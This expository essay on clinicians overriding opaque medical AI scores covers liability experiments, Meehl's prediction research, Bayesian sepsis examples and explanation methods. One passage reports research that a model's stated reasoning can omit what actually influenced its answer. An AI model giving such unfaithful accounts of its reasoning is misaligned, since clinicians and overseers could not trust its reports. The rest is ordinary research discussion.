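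| Participants | Standard dose, tool agreed | Standard dose, tool overridden | Non-standard dose, tool agreed | Non-standard dose, tool overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' averages, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

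In 2020, participants judged a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points more harshly if the doctor had overridden the tool, even though the dose and the patient's harm were the same. If the theory described jurors correctly, the two standard-dose columns would match. Overriding the tool also worsened judgments by 1.22 points when the dose was non-standard, whereas giving a non-standard dose worsened them by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore cared about standard care, but they cared more about whether the doctor had followed the software.

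Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty for overriding the tool had shrunk to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. The wording of the question had changed a little, so the smaller penalty may not mean that Americans had become less deferential to AI. Among the German physicians, some of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. They clearly marked down a colleague who overrode the tool to give a non-standard dose, but not one who overrode it to give the standard dose.

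A radiology study tested this more directly by having participants choose between the patient and the doctor. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the study, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In some versions no AI was involved. In others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the brain bleed, about 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and about 73 percent did when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding. When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50 percent did, which is too close to 56 percent to show that the AI's agreement protected the radiologist.

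Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that fewer participants blamed the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong. This gives clinicians a practical reason to want to know the positive predictive value of the tools they use. A radiologist who can show that half of a tool's flags are false can explain why she overrode one, but she lacks that explanation if her hospital never measures the figure.

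The same group then varied how many times the radiologist had looked at the scan. In this follow-up, whose preprint is *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent found the radiologist at fault if he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53 percent if he had looked at it twice. A second reading seems to protect a radiologist who disagrees with the AI, but it takes some of the time the software was supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

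### From mock jurors to real courts

These experiments are good evidence that people blame a doctor more when an override ends in harm. They don't show that overriding makes a doctor more likely to lose a lawsuit overall, because every story involved an injured patient, and the tool was right in every story where the doctor overrode it. The experiments therefore leave out doctors who correctly reject bad advice, and those doctors usually have no injured patient and face no lawsuit.

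A doctor's risk of liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being found liable if harm occurs. In a hypothetical case, following a recommendation would harm a patient 10 percent of the time, and the doctor's alternative would do so 5 percent of the time. If harm occurred, juries would find against her in 30 percent of cases if she had followed the tool and 50 percent if she had overridden it. Her risk of liability would be 3 percent if she followed it (0.10 × 0.30) and 2.5 percent if she overrode it (0.05 × 0.50). Overriding would therefore be safer for both her and the patient, provided she is right about the chances of harm. But if she thinks the two treatments are about equally risky, the higher chance of being found liable after an override gives her a reason to follow the tool.

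An online survey also differs greatly from a trial. The participants read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with each other before deciding. In the chemotherapy studies, nearly every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so people mostly thought the doctor's decision could have been reasonable even when they rated it lower. An average rating can't be converted into the probability that a doctor would lose in court. Tobia and colleagues add that most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind.

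The German physicians judged a colleague who accepted a non-standard dose from the tool as favorably as one who accepted the standard dose. Expert testimony might still correct some of the jurors' deference to software, but these ratings give little reason to expect it. Tacconelli and colleagues also acknowledge that there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to test any of these predictions.

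Courts could still influence what clinicians do before such cases arrive. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice norms to reach doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. Bernstein told Radiology Business that there are already "biases that are incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". A hospital lawyer who reads these experiments might well advise staff to document every time they disagree with a tool but not when they agree, which would make overriding more burdensome whether or not juries behave as the surveys suggest. There is even less evidence for nurses, because the defendant in every one of these experiments was a doctor.

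## When is a clinician justified in overriding a score that cannot be inspected?

Psychologists debated this question long before hospitals used software to score patients. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them by fixed rules. Meehl's evidence favoured the formula, but he also made the best-known argument for overriding one.

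### The case for following the score

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. The formula matched or beat the experts in all of them, although statisticians could have improved many of the formulas. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and there was little difference in the other 64. (In his preface to a 1996 reprint, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5 percent, though 8 out of 136 is closer to 6.)

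Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, draw a "Golden Rule" from this record. They argue that when a formula and an expert have the same evidence, the formula's predictions are at least as reliable as the expert's and usually more so. They state the rule for predictions about human affairs, and their examples extend well beyond medicine to a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than professional wine tasters did.

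A formula has the advantage of producing the same result from the same facts at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, while an expert may weigh them differently each time. Experts also seldom find out whether their predictions were right, so they have little chance to correct their habits. A nurse who accepts this argument should doubt her own judgement first when she disagrees with a sepsis score.

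The argument for deferring to a formula applies only if the formula works on patients like the clinician's. Epic's first sepsis model did far worse in Michigan than Epic had suggested in its documentation, and the success of other formulas doesn't make a bad one reliable. The argument also applies only if the formula uses the same evidence as the clinician. Grove and Meehl attributed the experts' better results in eight studies partly to chance and partly to the experts having information that the formula lacked.

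Bedside observation can be valuable even when an equation outperforms the clinician. In one early comparison, an equation did better than psychiatric staff using only the staff's own rather vague impressions of their patients. Clinicians may be better at noticing things than at combining what they notice.

### The broken leg

Meehl argued for exceptions by imagining a formula that gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor knows he has just broken his leg. Nobody should then rely on the 90 percent, even if the formula has an excellent record. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula may not have included any.

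A clinician has good reason to override a score when she knows a fact that is certain, nearly settles the question, and is missing from the formula. Few facts in a hospital meet all three conditions, and experts tend to think they have found one more often than they have. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's output and could depart from it. The experts made too many exceptions and would have been right more often if they had followed the formula every time.

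Opacity makes it hard for a clinician to check whether a score leaves out a fact she knows about the patient. Suppose a nurse wants to discount a sepsis alert because the patient has leukaemia, which can lower the white-cell count without any infection. If the model has no information about leukaemia, her correction is sound. If its developers trained it on many such patients, the score may already allow for the disease, and she would be correcting for it twice. A list of inputs would help but might not settle the matter, because a complex model could detect leukaemia indirectly from a chemotherapy order or a low platelet count, even if the disease is not on the list.

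An oncologist using an open tool such as PREDICT Breast can look up whether the model leaves out a fact that seems to justify an override. With an opaque tool, the clinician can still check whether the fact is in the patient's record. A score cannot reflect anything that was uncharted or that happened after it was calculated. What a patient has just said, how his skin feels or an unrecorded catheter is therefore a safer reason to override the score than a laboratory result, which the model has probably used.

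A clinician who cannot inspect a score can more easily justify objecting to the treatment than to the prediction. Adam Hart, for example, did not need to know anything about the model's inputs when he refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient.

### A leukaemia patient and a sepsis alert

A calculation shows how much it matters whether the model and the nurse are relying on the same fact. In a hypothetical case, a man with leukaemia has a low white-cell count but no fever (a fever with a very low count is an emergency whatever the software shows). His nurse has already considered the count and puts his chance of sepsis at 10 percent before the alert appears.

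Epic's second model flags 62 percent of patients with sepsis and 12.4 percent of those without it, according to Tuttle and colleagues' per-stay figures, which probably overstate the model's accuracy. An alert is therefore five times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without it (62 / 12.4). To update her odds of sepsis by Bayes' rule, the nurse multiplies them by this number, the likelihood ratio. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.56, or a probability of 36 percent.

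That answer assumes the alert gives her new evidence, but his white-cell count may have raised the score, and she has already considered it. Suppose that among leukaemia patients with counts as low as his, the alert appears in 75 percent of those with sepsis and 50 percent of those without it. The likelihood ratio for him is then only 1.5, and his chance of sepsis rises to 14 percent. If the alert reflects only the white-cell count, it should not change her estimate.

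The clinician's next step depends on the harm of each mistake. An action is worthwhile when the odds of sepsis exceed the harm of acting needlessly divided by the harm of failing to act when the patient has sepsis. If failing to test a patient with sepsis is 20 times as bad as a needless blood draw, the test is worth doing at odds above 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5 percent. Large volumes of fluid can harm a patient whose heart is weak after chemotherapy. If giving them needlessly is half as bad as withholding them from a patient who needs them, the odds must exceed 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33 percent.

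| What the alert reflects | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis | Blood test? | Large volume of fluid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the nurse has not counted | 5 | 36% | Yes | Barely |
| Partly the white-cell count | 1.5 | 14% | Yes | No |
| Only the white-cell count | 1 | 10% | Yes | No |

The harm ratios are invented, and a doctor would also look at the man's blood pressure before ordering fluid. But the table shows why a nurse can reasonably agree to the blood test while objecting to the fluid. She doesn't know which row applies, but the decision about the test is the same in every row.

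If she were surer that he was well, and had started at a 2 percent chance of sepsis, her decision would depend on how much new evidence the alert added. If the evidence were all new, his chance would rise to 9 percent, enough to justify the test. If it partly overlapped with what she already knew, his chance would rise only to 3 percent, which is not enough. Melissa Beebe said she was sure her alert was wrong, so she may have been in this position. If so, whether her patient's blood draw was worthwhile depended on the amount of overlap, which the display did not show her.

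### How many overrides have to be right?

A clinician who is right to override a score for one patient may still lower accuracy by overriding scores across many patients. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. If a clinician corrects 60 of its 100 errors but also reverses 45 of its correct outputs, 915 decisions end up right, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91.5 percent. If she corrects the same 60 errors but reverses 90 correct outputs, only 870 are right, and accuracy falls to 87 percent.

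Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a clinician reverses 60 percent of its errors. Her overrides reduce the total number of errors if she also reverses 5 percent of the correct outputs, but increase it if she reverses 10 percent. Because correct outputs outnumber errors by nine to one, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to reduce the total. With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Overriding therefore becomes harder to justify as a model improves, even if the clinician is as skilled as before.

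Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study were only about three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one (50 percent against 16 percent). If every decision were yes-or-no, overriding at those rates would produce more correct decisions than always following the model when the model was right less than about 75 percent of the time, and fewer when it was right more often.

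This arithmetic wrongly treats all mistakes in sepsis care as equally bad. With six false alerts for every true one, as in the first section's table, a nurse who dismissed alerts at random would usually be right. But if a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless blood draw, her dismissals do more good than harm only if they include more than 20 false alerts for each true one. She is therefore justified in dismissing alerts only if she is good at telling true alerts from false ones.

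### What radiologists do with a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested whether clinicians can combine their own evidence with a model's. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford and estimated the probability of each abnormality. They saw the X-rays either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI model called CheXpert, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

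The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined the AI's predictions with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 percent. But seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their estimates towards those predictions.

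In the average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and when the radiologist had been unsure, but they hurt when the AI was unsure and when the radiologist had been confident that there was none.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of the calculation the nurse made above:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

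A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for any overlap with her own reading. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight. It also fitted a model in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow could raise both a radiologist's suspicion and the AI's probability, and she would then count it twice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the same data, also finds that the radiologists underweighted the AI.

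If the leukaemia patient's nurse reasoned like these radiologists, she would treat a likelihood ratio of 5 as if it were about 1.5 (5 to the power of 0.26). Allowing for the d of 0.88 as well, she would put his chance of sepsis at 18 percent, whichever row of the table she was in. That is nearly right if the alert partly reflects the white-cell count. It is half of what it should be if the alert is new evidence, and nearly double if the alert only repeats what she knew. Her two mistakes would sometimes cancel out, but only by luck. (The numbers come from radiologists reading X-rays, so they illustrate the problem rather than predict what nurses do.)

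The experiment is also discouraging about the 1,000 decisions. It did not count overrides in the same way, but most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's prediction. Their departures from it therefore probably did more harm than good overall, as in the version where accuracy falls to 87 percent. The radiologists' extra information made a result like the 91.5 percent possible in principle, but they used it badly.

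Opacity does not fully explain why the radiologists counted the same evidence twice. The researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them its output for 50 example patients before they began, so they knew which evidence they shared with it. A list of inputs would let a nurse find out whether an alert reflects the white-cell count, but she might still not adjust her estimate correctly.

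Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist without it, unless training can correct these mistakes. That might suit X-rays, where one reading can replace another. It is harder to apply to a sepsis alert, because someone still has to look after the patient.

Clinicians might get better at overriding with more practice than a short experiment allows. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but this is weak evidence for either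 explanation because most individual disagreements would not affect whether a patient survived. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients were very different, at least one group was overriding at the wrong rate.

### Defer, consult or inquire

Philosophers disagree about how much a clinician should defer to an accurate program whose reasoning she cannot inspect. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, review the main positions and test them on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lungs, chronic kidney disease and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. The evidence on treating such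 small clots is mixed.

Some philosophers' arguments suggest that Dr Parker should defer to the score. Bjerring and Busch argue that if an AI system is more reliable than a doctor, she has an obligation to align her verdict with it, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist whose diagnosis of a skin lesion differs from an algorithm's, with equal confidence on both sides. They find it reasonable for her to defer because the algorithm's training probably drew on the opinions of several experts, though they recognise that she cannot easily decide how much weight to give its output without knowing how it was reached.

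This argument restates Meehl's case for the formula in ethical terms and depends on the same conditions. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated. They add that Dr Parker and the program have different evidence, because the program has compared the patient with many others, while she has seen that he is stable and heard that he fears bleeding. The second point is stronger because it would hold even if the software improved.

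By contrast, guidelines often give the human the final say. Pozzi and colleagues object that having the right to overrule the software does not help people decide when to do so. They cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, when staff overrode a computer that had stopped a rollercoaster. The staff thought the computer had made a mistake, but an empty carriage was stalled on the track ahead, and five people were seriously injured. Similar accidents with medical AI are largely undocumented, perhaps because few researchers have looked for them.

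Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement": if a diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, she must get a second opinion from another physician. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which neither can do with software. UC Davis came close to this rule when it said that a nurse with strong doubts about a sepsis alert should contact the physician. The rule suits cancer treatment, where a tumour board can often meet before treatment starts. It works much less well for a large clot or septic shock, because waiting can harm the patient and the second doctor may propose a third treatment.

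The rule also doesn't call for scrutiny when the doctor and the program agree. Both can be wrong, and their agreement may stop the doctor from looking further. This risk is especially high with a sepsis model whose inputs include the doctor's own orders, because its score may only reflect the doctor's judgment.

Pozzi and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as a reason to inquire. Dr Parker could repeat a test, gather more evidence, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. In their example, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which takes the program's advice into account without adopting it. This is sensible if the evidence supports a short course, but not merely because it lies between two opinions. If the patient needs either the full dose or nothing, a short course carries some risk of bleeding and gives too little protection.

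They offer no standard procedure for resolving disagreements because the sources of disagreement vary too much. This is hard on a nurse who has to act within the hour. The leukaemia calculation can help her because it shows when an inquiry is worthwhile. A blood test is a form of inquiry that does little harm and can produce evidence independent of both the nurse's judgment and the score. On this view, a nurse who doubts an alert often has good reason to draw the blood and to refuse to do what else the protocol requires until the result comes back, provided that waiting is safe.

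### What the patient wants

Evidence that formulas predict well does not show that they can decide how much a patient should mind a side effect. In the blood-thinner case, the program's recommendation aims to prevent another clot, while Dr Parker's aims to prevent bleeding. The two could differ even if they were based on the same probabilities of clotting and bleeding. In the leukaemia example, a patient who dreads intensive care and one who dreads needles could likewise reasonably set different harm ratios. A clinician who overrides a recommendation because of what the patient wants therefore need not claim to predict better than the model.

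Many oncologists seem inclined to leave the choice to the patient when an AI system's recommendation differs from their own. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Andrew Hantel, Gregory Abel and colleagues at Dana-Farber surveyed 204 American oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023 and published the results in 2024. They asked what the oncologists would do if an AI system selected a different treatment from the one they planned to recommend. The most common answer, given by only 37 percent, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Hantel took the result as a sign that many physicians are unsure how to act.

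The same oncologists held views that are hard to reconcile with that answer. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* reports that 85 percent thought oncologists should be able to explain how AI models work, but only 23 percent thought patients needed the same understanding. Just 28 percent were confident they could recognise a model whose data under-represented some groups of patients. Many would therefore be asking a patient to choose between two treatments without being confident that they could judge whether one of the recommendations was sound for someone like her.

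Letting the patient decide makes sense when the options involve different trade-offs, such as a longer life with more side effects. It makes less sense when the oncologist disputes the software's prediction about a fact, such as whether the tumour is likely to respond to a drug, because the patient is less able than either to predict this. If the oncologist knows of a relevant fact missing from the record, such as a heart condition, she should tell the patient that the software's recommendation did not take it into account.

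## Do explanations help a clinician reject a wrong score?

An oncologist can see whether a recommendation allowed for her patient's heart condition if the tool uses an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read and check the calculation. For complex models, developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output. In several experiments, clinicians were somewhat more accurate with such explanations than without them, but there is much less evidence that the explanations helped them notice when the output was wrong.

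### Dividing a score among the patient's findings

Many tools explain a score by showing how many points each finding about the patient added or took away. A popular way to calculate these feature contributions uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The same arithmetic can divide a score among findings.

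Suppose a sepsis model has only three features. It starts every patient at 5 points and then adds:

- 12 points for a fast heart rate;
- 6 points for a low white-cell count;
- 10 points for high lactate;
- 18 more points if the patient has both a fast heart rate and a low white-cell count.

A man with leukaemia has all three findings, so he scores 51 (5 + 12 + 6 + 10 + 18), above the alert threshold of 30.

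The 18 points that two findings produce together are hard to divide between them. The Shapley method starts from a patient with none of the findings, adds them one at a time and measures how far the score rises at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the rises for each finding.

| Order of adding the findings | Heart rate | White-cell count | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, white cells, lactate | 12 | 24 | 10 |
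| Heart rate, lactate, white cells | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| White cells, heart rate, lactate | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| White cells, lactate, heart rate | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Lactate, heart rate, white cells | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| Lactate, white cells, heart rate | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21 | 15 | 10 |

In the first row, the heart rate adds its own 12 points. The white-cell count then adds 24, which is its own 6 plus the joint 18. When the white-cell count comes before the heart rate, the joint 18 points go to the heart rate instead. The three averages and the starting 5 points add up to 51.

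These numbers would help the man's nurse by showing that his low white-cell count, which she already knew about and put down to leukaemia, raised his score. But she might also subtract the 15 points attributed to the count and conclude that he would still set off the alert with a score of 36. In fact, the model would give him 27 with a normal count (5 + 12 + 10) and raise no alert. The Shapley values are correct, but half of the joint effect is listed under heart rate, where she has no reason to look for it.

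The contributions also depend on the patient chosen as the starting point. On a leukaemia ward, it would be sensible to start from a patient with a low white-cell count. That patient scores 11, so the man's count would contribute nothing and his heart rate would contribute 30. Both versions describe the same model and the same score. (Real models also have too many features for this method to be practical by brute force. The 66 features in Epic's second sepsis model have about 74 billion billion possible combinations, so software uses shortcuts, some exact and some approximate.)

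Neither version shows whether the man has sepsis. Feature contributions show which inputs affected the score, and a clinician has to judge from other evidence whether those inputs should have affected it and whether the model left out relevant information.

Another method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the patient's. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the simple model may not accurately represent how the complex one works. She describes a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to recognise stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each classified more than 82 percent of the test scans correctly, but LIME marked partly different brain regions as important for each network. A neurologist who saw LIME's results for only one network could not tell whether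 a marked region mattered to the disease or just to that network.

### Heatmaps, counterfactuals and similar cases

For scans and photographs, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, measures how strongly each pattern detected in a late layer of the network affects the score for a diagnosis. It then colours the places where the influential patterns appear.

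A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the network's score, but not which feature in that area did. If the colour covers the lower left lung, the network may have responded to pneumonia, an old scar or the edge of a medical device. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn that clinicians tend to assume the network used the feature they would have used themselves.

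Adding a heatmap to an AI prediction may also do little to improve clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

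A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For the man with leukaemia, a normal white-cell count would have lowered the score to 27, and a normal heart rate would have lowered it to 21. Either would have prevented the alert. Normal lactate would not, because he would still have scored 41. This answers the nurse's question about the white-cell count more directly than the Shapley values do. However, a counterfactual describes the model, not the patient. A drug that slowed his heart would also stop the alert without treating any infection.

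Software can explain how a network classified an image by generating an altered version that the network would classify differently. The same review describes a randomised experiment in which 118 people understood these altered images better, and trusted them more, than two other kinds of explanation, including LIME. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians.

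A tool can also show past cases that resemble the patient's. This is close to how doctors learn, and it lets a dermatologist compare a mole with real examples. How much this helps depends on which cases the tool selects. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that retrieved similar images whose diagnosis matched its prediction. If such a tool mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the user sees melanomas that resemble the mole but none of the harmless moles that resemble it just as closely.

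### Reasons written by a language model

Xu and colleagues also tested written explanations. One neural network predicted the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could therefore only describe features of the image that fitted the diagnosis, not how the first network had reached its prediction.

In one case, the network classified an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma. The language model's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs and more often cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A clinician who checked such an explanation sentence by sentence might find nothing false and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

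When a single model gives both the answer and the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer, as the experiments with hints in exam questions showed. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". They argue that asking models to give users reasons for their outputs "should be actively discouraged", because the text looks like human thought and encourages people to defer to it. Their paper does not test this argument experimentally, and one of the trials described below found that step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate.

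### How a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case for interpretable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

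Doctors on the project knew that the pattern arose because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below average. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression.

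Caruana and colleagues showed that hospitals need not always sacrifice accuracy to get a model doctors can understand. Their model calculates risk by adding the values from a separate curve for each feature, such as age or blood pressure, and from a limited number of terms for pairs of features. Doctors can inspect each curve and remove or redraw any that are misleading. On records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a complex model made of many decision trees. Asthma was again linked to a lower predicted risk of death, as were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

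Doctors could see the pattern in the readable models, but they recognized it as dangerous only because they knew which patients went to intensive care and were reviewing the whole model before anyone used it. A doctor at the bedside who saw only a low score for one patient with asthma would have been much less likely to notice the problem. A list of feature contributions for that patient might have helped, since it would probably have shown asthma lowering the score, but the doctor would still have needed to stop and ask why.

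### Obvious faults that clinicians missed

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do question the score. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray for nine online cases of acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

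The first two cases came without AI, the next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from models trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

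According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians were right in 73 percent of their judgements without AI. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives the accuracy in each condition:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

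These heatmaps should have been easy to distrust. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights the bones instead of the lungs, because the model was estimating the patient's age from signs such as bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such faults and stop relying on the predictions.

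The study is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, at least for clinicians without special training in reading them. It does not show that every explanation would fail. With a heatmap, a clinician has to work out that colour on the collarbone means the model is using the wrong information. She might react differently to a sentence saying that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age, but the study did not test one.

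### A cancer tool with no bar for the missing emergency

The best evidence from cancer care concerns CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit a patient with cancer and COVID-19. It uses a random forest to score each patient from 0 to 3. It recommends discharge for a score below 1, and a score above 2.3 indicates a high risk of severe COVID-19.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals ten invented cases. In the first five, participants saw the recommendation and the score. In the other five, they also saw a two-part explanation. A bar chart showed feature contributions, calculated with Shapley values, and a plot placed the patient among the past patients used to build the model and showed each one's outcome. An attentive reader could have seen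 from the plot that some patients who died had scores low enough for discharge.

Each set of five included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. Daniel, in the first set, had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier. His dying cancer cells were releasing their contents into his blood faster than his kidneys could clear them, a complication called tumour lysis syndrome. Christine, in the second set, needed to stay in hospital because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it accounted for neither problem.

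Fifteen of the 23 participants agreed to discharge Daniel. Eleven agreed to discharge Christine, whose case came with an explanation, so nearly half still followed dangerous advice despite having one. Wysocki and colleagues list a reduction in automation bias among the explanation's benefits, but this comparison cannot establish that the explanation helped, because Daniel and Christine were different patients, everyone saw the cases in the same order, and the groups are small.

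Readers could hardly have spotted the problem from the bar chart, because it ranked only the findings that the model used. A complication that the model ignored had no bar, so they would have had to notice its absence. All feature contributions have this limit, and it affects exactly the cases that Meehl's broken leg example describes, where the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include.

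Participants also spent their time differently when they had an explanation. The median time for a decision that agreed with the tool fell from 48 seconds to 38, while the median for a decision against it rose from 61 to 84. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the explanations encouraged people to agree quickly. Practice could also account for the faster agreement, since the explained cases came last, but it would not account for the slower disagreement. (That second change was small enough to be due to chance.)

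Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. Afterwards, 57 percent said the explanation had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool was wrong, and 17 percent said they understood this less well than before. Average trust and satisfaction did not clearly change. The explanation seemed most welcome in doubtful cases, where about half of the participants said it made the tool more helpful.

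### Fluent text and skin disease

Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of output in a much larger experiment. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, first without AI and then with it, or the other way round. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

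| What people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

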